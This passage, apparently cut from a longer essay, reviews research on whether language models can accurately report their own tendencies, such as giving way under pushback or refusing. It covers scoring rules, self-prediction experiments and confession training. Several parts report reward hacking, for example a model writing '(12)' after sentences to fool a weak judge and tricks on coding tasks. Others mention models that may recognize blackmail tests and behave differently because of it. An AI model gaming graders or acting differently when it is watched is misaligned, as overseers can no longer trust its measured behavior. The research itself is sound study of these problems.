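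Under the Brier score, "I never give way" sets q to 0 everywhere. It costs 1 whenever the model gives way and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.35. Reporting 35% in every context costs 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The conditional report of 10%, 40% and 90% costs

0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.135

The gap between the two accurate reports, 0.2275 − 0.135 = 0.0925, is the variance of the behavior rate between contexts. The variance is the average squared distance of each context's rate from the overall rate:

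0.5 × (0.10 − 0.35)² + 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.35)² + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.35)² = 0.03125 + 0.00075 + 0.0605 = 0.0925

A single number, the overall rate P(b), is off by p(b | c) − P(b) in each context. The Brier score squares that error, so naming the contexts improves the expected score by the weighted average of these squared errors. Here about two thirds of the improvement comes from the companion, and almost none comes from the expert users, whose 40% is close to the overall rate.

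Now suppose that a company which sells companion apps licenses the same model. Its conversations have weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and the overall rate is

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.835

| Report | Loss, original mix | Loss, companion company |
|---|---|---|
| "I never give way" | 0.35 | 0.835 |
| "I give way 35% of the time" | 0.2275 | 0.373 |
| "I give way 83.5% of the time" | 0.4627 | 0.1378 |
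| 10%, 40% and 90% by context | 0.135 | 0.0975 |

If a developer carefully measured the rate as 35% and trained the model to report that figure, the model would give the companion company's customers a badly wrong answer. The conditional report is correct for both companies and has the lowest loss in both columns.

### Whose conversations count

Both 35% and 83.5% are true of this model, and choosing between them is a reference-class problem. Any single event belongs to many classes, and the frequency can differ in each. A conversation with the companion is one of all the model's conversations, one of those in which it plays a companion, and one of those this user has started. The model has a rate of giving way for each class, and none of these classes is the only correct one for the conversation.

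Vetter's account of fragility shows how a frequency depends on which cases are counted. An ordinary fragile object may break in 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in fewer than 1% of all the situations it could be in, since in most of them it sits safely in a cupboard. Manley and Wasserman's "suitable proportion" could therefore be almost any proportion, and Vetter complains that they don't say what makes one suitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is extremely hard to say how much each case should count.

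Several mixes of contexts could be reasonable for calculating a model's overall rate. The developer could use its total traffic, which describes the typical conversation but perhaps not the typical user, since heavy users account for more than their share of conversations. A business that builds on the model would prefer its own customers' conversations. Testers often run each prompt equally often, as Diep did. Equal weights in the example above would give 46.7%, which describes neither company. For a user who has only talked to the companion, the rate is 90%.

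In his classic treatment of the reference class problem, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A conditional report does something close to this by giving rates for particular contexts. The rate for the context a person is asking in is a better forecast than any average over contexts they aren't in.

Conditional reports only reduce this problem, because a context such as ordinary chat is itself a mixture. Its 10% rate might come from an even blend of factual questions, where the model gives way 1% of the time, and requests for advice, where it does so 19% of the time. If advice came to make up nine tenths of ordinary chat, the rate would be 17.2%, and the report of 10% would be wrong. A conditional report stays true under a new mix of contexts only if the mix inside each context stays roughly the same. The developer's choice of contexts therefore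 matters. If it ignored the kind of task, which mattered most in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the reports would be vulnerable to this error.

### How long the list must be

One objection is that the list of conditions never ends. Any context can be divided into narrower ones, and someone can always write a system prompt that nobody has tested. If a correct self-description has to cover every context, no model will be able to give one.

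The definition doesn't require that, however. A report can be correct about broad contexts without describing the differences within them, and the Brier score measures how much each further distinction improves the report. In the example, a report with only two entries, 90% as a companion and 21% otherwise, has a loss of about 0.152, which achieves 82% of the improvement that the full list offers over a single number. Splitting off the expert users instead would achieve barely 1%. Dividing ordinary chat into facts and advice, at 1% and 19%, would lower the loss by only 0.004. A developer can add the most informative distinction first and stop when the next one would lower the loss only slightly. Every split also leaves fewer test conversations for each entry, so past some point the extra detail is mostly sampling error.

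People seem to do something similar when they describe one another. Before the main study at the summer camp, the researchers asked children and staff to tell them everything they knew about particular children. The descriptions included many conditions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". When the researchers grouped these conditions, two features stood out: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child. They used those two features to define the study's five situations.

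Mischel and Shoda warn that situations defined by features that matter to the researcher but not to the people in them, such as the particular room or activity, won't produce stable patterns of behavior. A developer could make the same mistake, because conversations are easy to sort by product or subscription plan, and the model may respond to neither.

A more serious problem with stopping early is that the score doesn't reflect the stakes. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is about the dose of a medicine, and the model gives way in 95% of those. Grouping them with ordinary chat at 10% raises the expected loss by only about 0.0007, which makes the condition seem hardly worth mentioning, yet a patient would want to hear about it first. The weights on different contexts don't affect whether a conditional report is true, but they do affect which conditions seem worth including, and frequency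 is a poor guide to that. Since a true report may list any contexts, a developer can deliberately include the rare and dangerous ones. Finding them is harder, because they may stay hidden until one comes up in use.

### Short answers

The other common complaint is surely right that nobody who asks an assistant whether it flatters people wants a table, but a user rarely needs the whole table. Someone talking to the companion needs only the companion's entry, which the assistant can give in one sentence, such as "Yes, as this character I usually end up agreeing with you." The full table is for the developer, or for a business deciding where to use the model.

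A self-description that uses words instead of numbers can be almost as useful, because having the right conditions matters more than having precise percentages. If a user takes "rarely", "sometimes" and "usually" to mean 15%, 50% and 80%, all three estimates are wrong, but the expected loss rises only from 0.135 to about 0.141. That is still far below the 0.2275 that results from giving only the exact overall rate.

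Conditional descriptions aren't especially hard for people to understand. In Mendoza-Denton and Mischel's experiments, reported in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, people who learned how someone's behavior differed by situation used the pattern to infer the person's motives and traits. Someone who is warm to superiors and cold to subordinates makes a different impression from someone who does the opposite, even if both are warm half the time.

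The weak point in this reply is that the model has to pick the right entry. It must recognize from the conversation that it is in the companion's situation and not in ordinary chat, although operators rarely label their prompts that way. It must then answer truthfully about the companion while still speaking as the companion. Diep's "neurosurgeon" mostly failed to mention being an AI. A model with an accurate table could still pick the wrong entry, and a user whose companion replies "I'd never just agree with you" has no way of noticing.

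## View three: only claims about particular responses can be checked

The companion's user could check the model's claim if it were about a single reply. If the model said, "I agreed with you just now, although you gave me no new reason," the user could reread that reply and see whether this was true. The user can't do that with "I'd never just agree with you," which covers every conversation the two might have.

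On this view, training should reward only reports about a single response. The report can come before the response, as a prediction, or after it, as an admission. Either way, the developer checks the report against the sampled response. The developer doesn't have to choose a mix of contexts, because the prompt supplies the context. The same prompt can still produce different responses, but the developer can send it 20 times and use the share that show the behavior as the ground truth.

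### Predicting an answer before giving it

The method comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for the next animal after sheep, lion and cow, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to suppose that it had received this prompt and to give the second character of its answer. If the recorded answer was "horse", the correct prediction was "o". They asked for a property of the answer because, if asked for the whole answer, the model could ignore the word "suppose" and just respond to the prompt. The model also had to predict without first reasoning in writing.

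Other questions asked whether a number would be even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The fine-tuning data consisted of about 30,000 questions, each paired with its true answer. The training prompts came from six datasets and the test prompts from six others. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training, GPT-4o's accuracy on the test datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

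The gain might only mean that GPT-4o had learned what models like it tend to write. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off near 35% after 10,000 examples, so extra data didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

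A second experiment tested whether the predictions would change when the model's behavior did. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts too. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, though no one had trained it on questions about the new behavior. A model that had memorized facts about its old behavior would have matched the old behavior more often. But when fine-tuned on more than 1,000 or so samples, models began to lose the ability to predict themselves at all.

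The last test was about probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random sampling is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If a model at temperature 1 names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second character of its answer is "a" 70% of the time, and a calibrated model would predict "a" with 70% probability.

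The training data did not directly teach the models the true probabilities. All the labels came from temperature 0, where the label is always the more likely answer, so the loss rewarded certainty. Labels drawn at temperature 1 would have taught the true probabilities, because the fine-tuning loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. Even with the temperature 0 labels, training Llama to predict itself cut its average calibration error on the animal prompts from 23.0 to 8.7 points when Binder and colleagues sampled 1,000 new prompts 20 times each at temperature 1. Training to predict another model cut the error only to 21.3 points. Llama had no clear advantage on two other properties.

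The method failed on longer answers. Models predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes these predictions by self-simulation. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally compute the next word, perhaps "Fuji", and then read off the second letter, "u". A whole review may be too much to compute this way.

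The advantage didn't extend to pushback either. Llama, trained to predict whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. So the training produced usable forecasts of how Llama responds to pushback, but they didn't depend on information available only to Llama.

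### What later tests found

Several researchers have since questioned whether models have privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' stated judgments about sentences with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. The more alike two models were, the better one's judgments matched the other's probabilities, and a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but attributes this to the abstractions each model has learned and says the results don't show that models are aware of their own processing.

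Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The test must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it from the input alone. The report must come from a second-order computation, one that represents the model's own internal states as such. Their experiments examined two other setups. In the first, models had to predict labels derived from their internal activity, and simple classifiers given only the input did as well. In the second, models had to detect when researchers had altered that activity, but they often reported tampering when the researchers had only added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

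Singh and colleagues didn't rerun Binder's experiments. They grant that self-simulation satisfies the first condition, but point out that it needs nothing second-order, since the model computes an answer and extracts a property from it. They also note that fine-tuning may install an ability that the model previously lacked. Neither point should matter to a developer who only wants accurate reports, because a report produced by self-simulation can still be correct. But self-simulation works for one prompt at a time, and a question about what a model usually does has no single answer to simulate. This may be why *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that single-prompt training didn't improve predictions of general tendencies.

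For a developer, it matters more whether the reports stay accurate on realistic questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used automated agents to find odd behaviors and test their causes by editing prompts. One model, Gemma 3 27B, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". They then trained other models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change what they had just done. The accuracy gains carried over to new sources of prompts and to questions about planted hints, and the trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same transcripts. However, when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about both models, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model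 predicted its own.

Some evidence points the other way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behavior help observers predict that behavior more than other models' explanations do, even when those models are stronger. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

Another concern is that training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so the labels may be out of date before training ends. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say how their answer would differ without some part of the prompt, such as a hint or a line about the user's role. They kept the original labels throughout but added a penalty for drifting from the original behavior. The models still drifted somewhat, and where the old label and the new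 behavior disagreed, the explanations matched the new behavior in 79% and 82% of cases on two sycophancy tasks and 63% on a refusal task. Without the penalty, the explanations fit the original behavior better than the current one. Developers may therefore not need to relabel constantly, as long as the model's behavior doesn't change much.

### Do models know when they will refuse?

Refusal is a natural test because users care about it and it's fairly easy to recognize. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm, and added two paraphrases of each. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent the same request in a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't see its prediction and act to match it, and compared the response with the prediction.

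The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, first overall and then by how often the model actually refused the request across its three wordings.

| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
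| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

Llama scored low because it predicted far more refusals than it gave. Sonnet 4 made the same mistake less often, and 60 of its 63 errors were predicted refusals that never happened. The scores in the two middle columns are better than they look. With three wordings, a refusal rate between 20% and 40% means the model refused one of them, so even a forecaster who knew the exact rate and always predicted compliance would be right only two thirds of the time.

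Accuracy also varied by topic. The two Claude models were right on 98.9% to 100% of hate speech requests but did worst on weapons, where a question about history or chemistry can resemble a dangerous one. GPT-5.2 scored lower on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%) than on weapons, although Gondil describes weapons as the hardest topic for every model, at 85.6% to 91.9%. For some models, confidence ratings helped show which predictions were right. Sonnet 4.5 gave its top rating to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama was right on only 76.3% of its top-rated predictions, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors had the top rating.

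Gondil did not have a second model predict the first one's refusals, so these scores may reflect general knowledge of what assistants refuse. A rough calculation suggests that such knowledge could be enough to match Sonnet 4's score. Models refused 0.3% of requests at the middle level of harm and 57% at the next level up. If they never refused the two mildest levels and always refused the worst, then predicting compliance for the three mildest levels and refusal for the rest would be right about 93% of the time, the same as Sonnet 4.

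### Confessions

A model can also report on an answer it has already given. In 2025 Manas Joglekar and others at OpenAI published a method for training this, which they call confessions. After its main answer, the model is asked for a report listing what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did each of those things, and any uncertainties or judgment calls. A second model judges the report, and the reward for it depends only on honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it got by cheating, and also gets the confession reward if it admits it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

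A false confession could fool its judge too, but Barak and colleagues argue that an honest one usually earns more reward. Suppose a genuine solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favors the trick. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of getting past the judge, a true one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the trick.

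They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words. During training, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, ending near 100%, even though the same weak judge graded them. In a separate comparison on other kinds of misbehavior, training made models much more likely to admit a fault they had really committed, and had little effect when there was none. Confessions failed more often when the model had been confused than when it had deliberately broken a rule.

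Honesty is less predictable when training doesn't reward it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49% between runs, but the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The use of a polite phrase varied just as widely when no rule governed it, and became almost perfectly consistent once training tied it to an explicit cue. So a developer who wants a model to admit failures probably has to train it to do so.

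Confession training adjusts the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could in principle make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this risk by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights, which is switched off while the model does its normal work. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing weights, because the confessing model can use the internal activity behind its answer, but they hadn't yet tested whether this makes confessions more accurate. They also acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what the report asks about but leave out a fault that nobody asked about.

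### The user who asks about "usually"

Confessions are probably the best case for this view. The judge needs no labels prepared in advance, so a developer can add confessions to every training task. A user can also act on a confession immediately. For example, someone who reads "I changed my recommendation because you insisted, not because of anything you told me" can go back to the original advice.

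But a person deciding whether to consult an assistant about leaving a job wants to know beforehand whether it will give way, when there is no response yet for it to confess to. The person could ask for a prediction, but would have to spell out a conversation that hasn't happened. The relevant answer is also several turns long, and the models Binder and colleagues trained couldn't predict answers of that kind. Binder and colleagues admit that their tasks currently have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know how a model would respond to a prompt can run the model on it.

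A defender of this view might suggest adding up the reports on single responses, but someone would still have to choose which conversations to count, and the view was meant to avoid that choice. Suppose 10,000 confessions include 900 admissions of giving way. Anyone with the records can check the claim "I admitted giving way in 9% of those conversations", but "I give way 9% of the time" holds only if those conversations are the right ones to count. Mistakes in the confessions would also make the total wrong. If models admit only three quarters of their lapses and never confess falsely, they gave way in 12% of the conversations.

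The defender's best reply is that an assistant should decline the general question and say, "I can't tell you how I usually behave, but I'll tell you if I think I've just given in." That answer is honest, and it may be more useful than a percentage to someone in the middle of a conversation. But developers would have to train assistants to give it. An assistant trained to describe only single responses will still answer questions about its habits, based on whatever the rest of its training taught it about itself.

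## View four: outside measurement should replace self-knowledge

An assistant's training probably teaches it more about AI assistants in general than about itself. Its pretraining text discusses chatbots at length, but ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own habits. An assistant that says "I hold firm under pushback" may therefore be describing a typical assistant rather than itself.

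The fourth view holds that this is the usual case, so developers should rely on published measurements rather than models' descriptions of their own tendencies. The assistant could quote those figures, but nobody would treat its unaided opinion as evidence. Most of the support for this view comes from experiments by Blandfort and Pawar, who asked whether a model's description of itself is really about that model.

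### What a self-report has to beat

Blandfort and Pawar test how a model responds to pushback on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The model answers 20 questions per subject, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is right. The behavior rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. In a separate conversation for each subject, they describe the situation and ask the model in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. They then compare the predicted rates with the measured ones.

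The researchers ran nine tests of this kind, each divided into conditions such as the exam subjects. The twelve entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those three entered once with reasoning on and once with it off. The researchers used one part of the data to choose the best wording for each question, wrote down their predictions, and then scored the other part once.

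The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, and a model that predicts the same rate everywhere gets 0. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a model that predicts 1%, 2% and 3% when the true rates are 30%, 60% and 90% gets a perfect score. The models' first-person answers were also too flattering, which this score doesn't penalize.

Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because the measured rates contain sampling noise. Suppose a model's true rates average 30% and typically differ from subject to subject by 10 percentage points. A rate measured on 20 questions also has a typical error of about 10 points. A forecaster who knew every true rate would have a correlation of only about 0.70 with the measured rates, a limit called the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this ceiling for each model on each test and dropped the combinations where it was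 below about 0.71. Without this step, a low score could reflect either a lack of self-knowledge or measurements too noisy to predict.

A high score wouldn't prove self-knowledge either. If every assistant gives way more often in moral philosophy than in arithmetic, a model could predict its own pattern from that fact alone. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared each model's predictions with several that don't depend on self-knowledge. They asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", averaged the other models' answers about themselves, and averaged the other models' measured rates. A model that knows something particular about itself should predict its own behavior more accurately than any of these.

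This is a harder test than the one Binder and colleagues used, which compared each model with a single rival trained on the same data. Singh and colleagues describe an even stricter standard, proposed by Song and others, under which a model has privileged access only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing. Averaging rates that someone has already measured takes almost no computing.

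### Answers that fit any assistant

The table gives the average correlation over all the models and tests that Blandfort and Pawar could score.

| Information given | Who or what the prediction comes from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Its measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
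| The same measured rates | Another model acting as analyst | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | +0.35 |
| None | Other models' measured behavior (averaged) | +0.53 |

Models given only a description scored barely better than chance. More information helped, but asking a model about itself never produced the best score, whatever it was given. When models were given the exact items, asking about "AI agents in general" scored 0.03 higher than asking about "you", with a 95% interval from 0.10 higher to 0.03 lower. The general question may not be better, but there is no sign that asking a model about itself adds anything.

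The +0.35 for other models' answers is slightly unfair to the model under test, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. A cleaner comparison scores one model's answers against every model's behavior. With the exact items, answers correlated at +0.27 with the answerer's own behavior and +0.25 with that of other models, an advantage of 0.02.

On the development data, the six smaller models predicted their own exam results better (+0.41) than one another's (+0.21) when given the questions and the name of the model to predict. This first looked like self-knowledge, but a model's predictions about another model fit the predicting model's own results (+0.28) better than the other model's (+0.21). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model shown a question starts working out its own answer, whichever model it is asked about. This resembles the self-simulation that Binder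 and colleagues described. In the final test data, the advantage in self-prediction on exam questions nearly vanished, with scores of +0.43 for a model's own results and +0.40 for other models'.

Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four tests where tiers could be compared, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give somewhat better self-reports, but with so few models the trend could be due to chance. The measurements date from the summer of 2026, and newer models may differ.

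A small correlation also gives some reason to doubt the fourth view. Even with the part predicted by other models' behavior removed, the models' answers about the exact items had a correlation of +0.12 with their own behavior, mostly on pushback and demographic bias. This could come from a trace of self-knowledge, or from general knowledge about AI that the other models in the comparison happened not to reflect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

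### How much there is to know about one model

If every model found the same subjects hard, no model would have anything distinctive to report about its exam results. A null result there would say little about self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test belongs to the particular model:

self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing r by c corrects for noise, and squaring the result gives the proportion of reliable variation in the model's rates that the other models account for. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, that proportion is about 0.44, and the self-specific share is the remaining 0.56.

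| Test | Self-specific share | Other models' behavior | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | +0.83 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Picking a wrong answer for points | 0.10 | +0.89 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 | +0.46 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.69 | +0.38 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| Demographic bias in decisions | 0.76 | +0.31 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
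| Breaking airline policy for a customer | 0.97 | −0.09 | +0.11 | −0.09 |

Both of the model's own predictions in this table use the exact test items. On exam accuracy, the other models' behavior predicts nearly everything, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. On the airline policy test, the other models' behavior predicts nothing, so self-knowledge would have given the model a clear advantage.

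In the airline tests, the models did predict their behavior better when asked about themselves than about agents in general, by 0.20 on both tests. But other models' answers about themselves did as well or better, with gains of 0.24 on breaking policy and 0.21 on handing over. If the models had special knowledge of their own conduct at the help desk, other models' answers shouldn't have predicted it as well. Each of these correlations also rests on only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of a conversation that could run to 40 steps. The airline setting is therefore one of the weakest tests of self-knowledge, even though it gives the models the most to know about.

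The demographic bias test is probably the best evidence for the fourth view. It asks the model for yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and parole, and compares how often the model favors otherwise similar applicants from different demographic groups. Models differ a good deal in their patterns of bias, and the model saw everything that defined each of the 33 conditions. Even so, its answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general. But five of the twelve entries had rates too noisy to score, so the result comes from the other seven.

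Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper bound and use it mainly to rank the tests. The share depends on which other models are in the comparison, and a model may be unable to report some of its stable quirks.

### Do other tests agree?

Whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model can say in which situations it misbehaves more, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked whether models that describe themselves as, for example, more cautious than other models really are. The questionnaire had 300 items about habits typical of AI assistants, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers were very consistent. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

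People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of .09 with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded. Wordiness was a partial exception (.40), but its interval included zero. With only 25 models, Contreras can't exclude a weak relation for any single trait, but a strong one across all five looks unlikely.

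The failure also appears for single prompts. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how often its solution to a small programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions. The model answered 92%, explaining that calling max() was the "most common choice" for that kind of problem. Only one of its five solutions called any function on the list. Five samples give a rough estimate, but if 92% were right, a set of five would include one or fewer such solutions only about once in 5,000 times. The model had given a reasonable account of how programmers usually write such code. Zeng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate failure, and current models did show some skill on the whole benchmark. Training improved that skill, though the researchers doubt that the gains came from privileged access.

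The strongest evidence against the fourth view comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, whose questionnaires asked about one specific behavior at a time. Across eleven models, stated intentions and attitudes had an average correlation of +0.40 with later behavior in the same conversation, excluding a test of implicit bias. That is about what psychologists find in people. The correlation was +0.67 for honesty and +0.47 for sycophancy. On implicit bias it was negative, and models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes later produced more of them.

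A model that can see its own questionnaire answers might simply act in line with them, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the tests in separate conversations. The link between self-reports and behavior partly held for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for sycophancy. Differences in how stable the behaviors are explain much of this. Under matched settings, a model's implicit bias was nearly the same from one conversation to the next, while its sycophancy wasn't reproducible at all. Self-reports may therefore be useful for stable tendencies, but a user who asks a model in advance about its sycophancy, which depends heavily on the conversation, would learn little.

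### Useful answers without self-knowledge

A defender of self-reports could reply that users want a correct answer, whether or not it is self-specific. If all assistants give way on personal decisions far more than on facts, an assistant with a good theory of how assistants behave can warn the user correctly. This is why asking about AI agents in general has some value. But the warning will be wrong for a model that differs from the rest, and users choosing between assistants need to know exactly where they differ.

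The defender could also say that the questions were too fine-grained. Most people couldn't say whether they give in more easily about astronomy or virology, but they may know that they give in to their parents and not to their colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar chose the conditions and asked for one number in each, which they acknowledge may lose conditional knowledge. A model that would say "I give way if the user sounds upset" couldn't express that in a percentage for virology. They also can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, and their attempts to make honest answers easier didn't generally help.

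All nine tests are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. This matters less for self-reports than for the proposal to rely on testing. Exposure to the tests should make it easier for a model to predict its results, but the predictions were poor anyway.

Second, some models never misbehaved in the tests. Neither version of GPT-5.5 took a harmful action in the blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction scenarios, across 24 conditions with 20 attempts each. Zero in 480 attempts suggests an average rate below about 0.6% in those scenarios. It also leaves no variation to predict, so Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude these results. They note that the model may have recognized the tests. If so, a published rate of zero would describe how GPT-5.5 behaves when it recognizes a test, and a user relying on that figure could be as badly misled as one relying on a self-report.

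Outside measurement also generalizes poorly. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a description of each situation, ran the tested model on them, and used the results as predictions. These predictions scored +0.14, lower than asking the tested model about the exact items. The method worked well only on the blackmail scenarios and their companions (+0.56), and it did worse there when the scenario writer could see the originals (+0.27). The new versions copied the look of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure. Models behaved well in nearly every imitation of a lethal scenario, although the rate of bad behavior in the original reached 85%. Measuring a tendency in one setting may therefore reveal little about it in another that looks the same.

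Automated graders can introduce errors of their own. Contreras found that models' self-descriptions of their responsiveness, or how well they adapt to and engage with the user, correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The gap comes from a single comparison and may be due to chance. If it is real, AI judges may partly share the models' idea of a good assistant, and a tester who used only AI judges would conclude that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

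### Letting the model quote its record

Blandfort and Pawar propose giving a model that must say something about itself access to its own behavioral record through retrieval, in which software adds relevant stored documents to the prompt. A developer would store measured behavior rates by context, and the assistant could then describe itself accurately even if it could not introspect. For example, an entry might record that this version, speaking as a companion, dropped its advice on a personal decision in 41 of 50 test conversations. If a user asked whether it gives way, the companion could answer, "In tests, I dropped my advice in about four out of five conversations like this one."

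This avoids a problem with fine-tuning, which in their experiments changed the behavior the model was learning to describe. The developer can replace the entries whenever it updates the model, and outsiders can audit them. Collecting them needn't be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent roughly $1 to $2 on each investigation of what causes an odd behavior, including 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts. They also point out that anyone able to run the model can test such an edit directly. This works better than reading the model's internal activity, the other kind of outside inspection they tried. Three tools for that did no better than reading the transcript alone.

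Blandfort and Pawar have not built such a system, but their results suggest that its record would be reliable for contexts someone had tested and much less so for the rest. Models that saw their measured rates in some conditions scored only +0.19 when predicting the remaining ones. A different model scored +0.28 with the same record, so a developer might leave the forecasting to separate software. Neither score is high enough for a user to depend on the predictions.

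Businesses write new system prompts all the time, and most will have no measurements on record. The assistant could say that nobody has measured its behavior in this setting, which is honest but unhelpful. Or it could quote the rate from the most similar setting on record, but that may be no better than a guess if the tendency changes a lot between the two settings.

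## Which tendencies stay the same across contexts

Quoting the rate from the most similar tested setting is safe if the tendency hardly changes between settings. The four views differ on how many tendencies are this stable. If most are, a developer can train a model on short general sentences that will seldom be wrong. If few are, such sentences will often mislead users, and someone has to measure the conditions and list them.

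A tendency can be stable in level or in rank. It is stable in level if the rate of the behavior is about the same in every context, so a description like "I rarely do that" is true wherever a user asks. It is stable in rank if the model shows the behavior more than other models in every context, or less in every context, even though its own rate changes. For example, one assistant might give way in 5% of arguments about facts and 60% of arguments about personal choices, while another gives way in 10% and 80%. The first can truthfully say that it is firmer than the second on both topics, but no single rate describes either assistant. Most of the evidence for stable tendencies in language models is about rank.

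### Habits on everyday tasks

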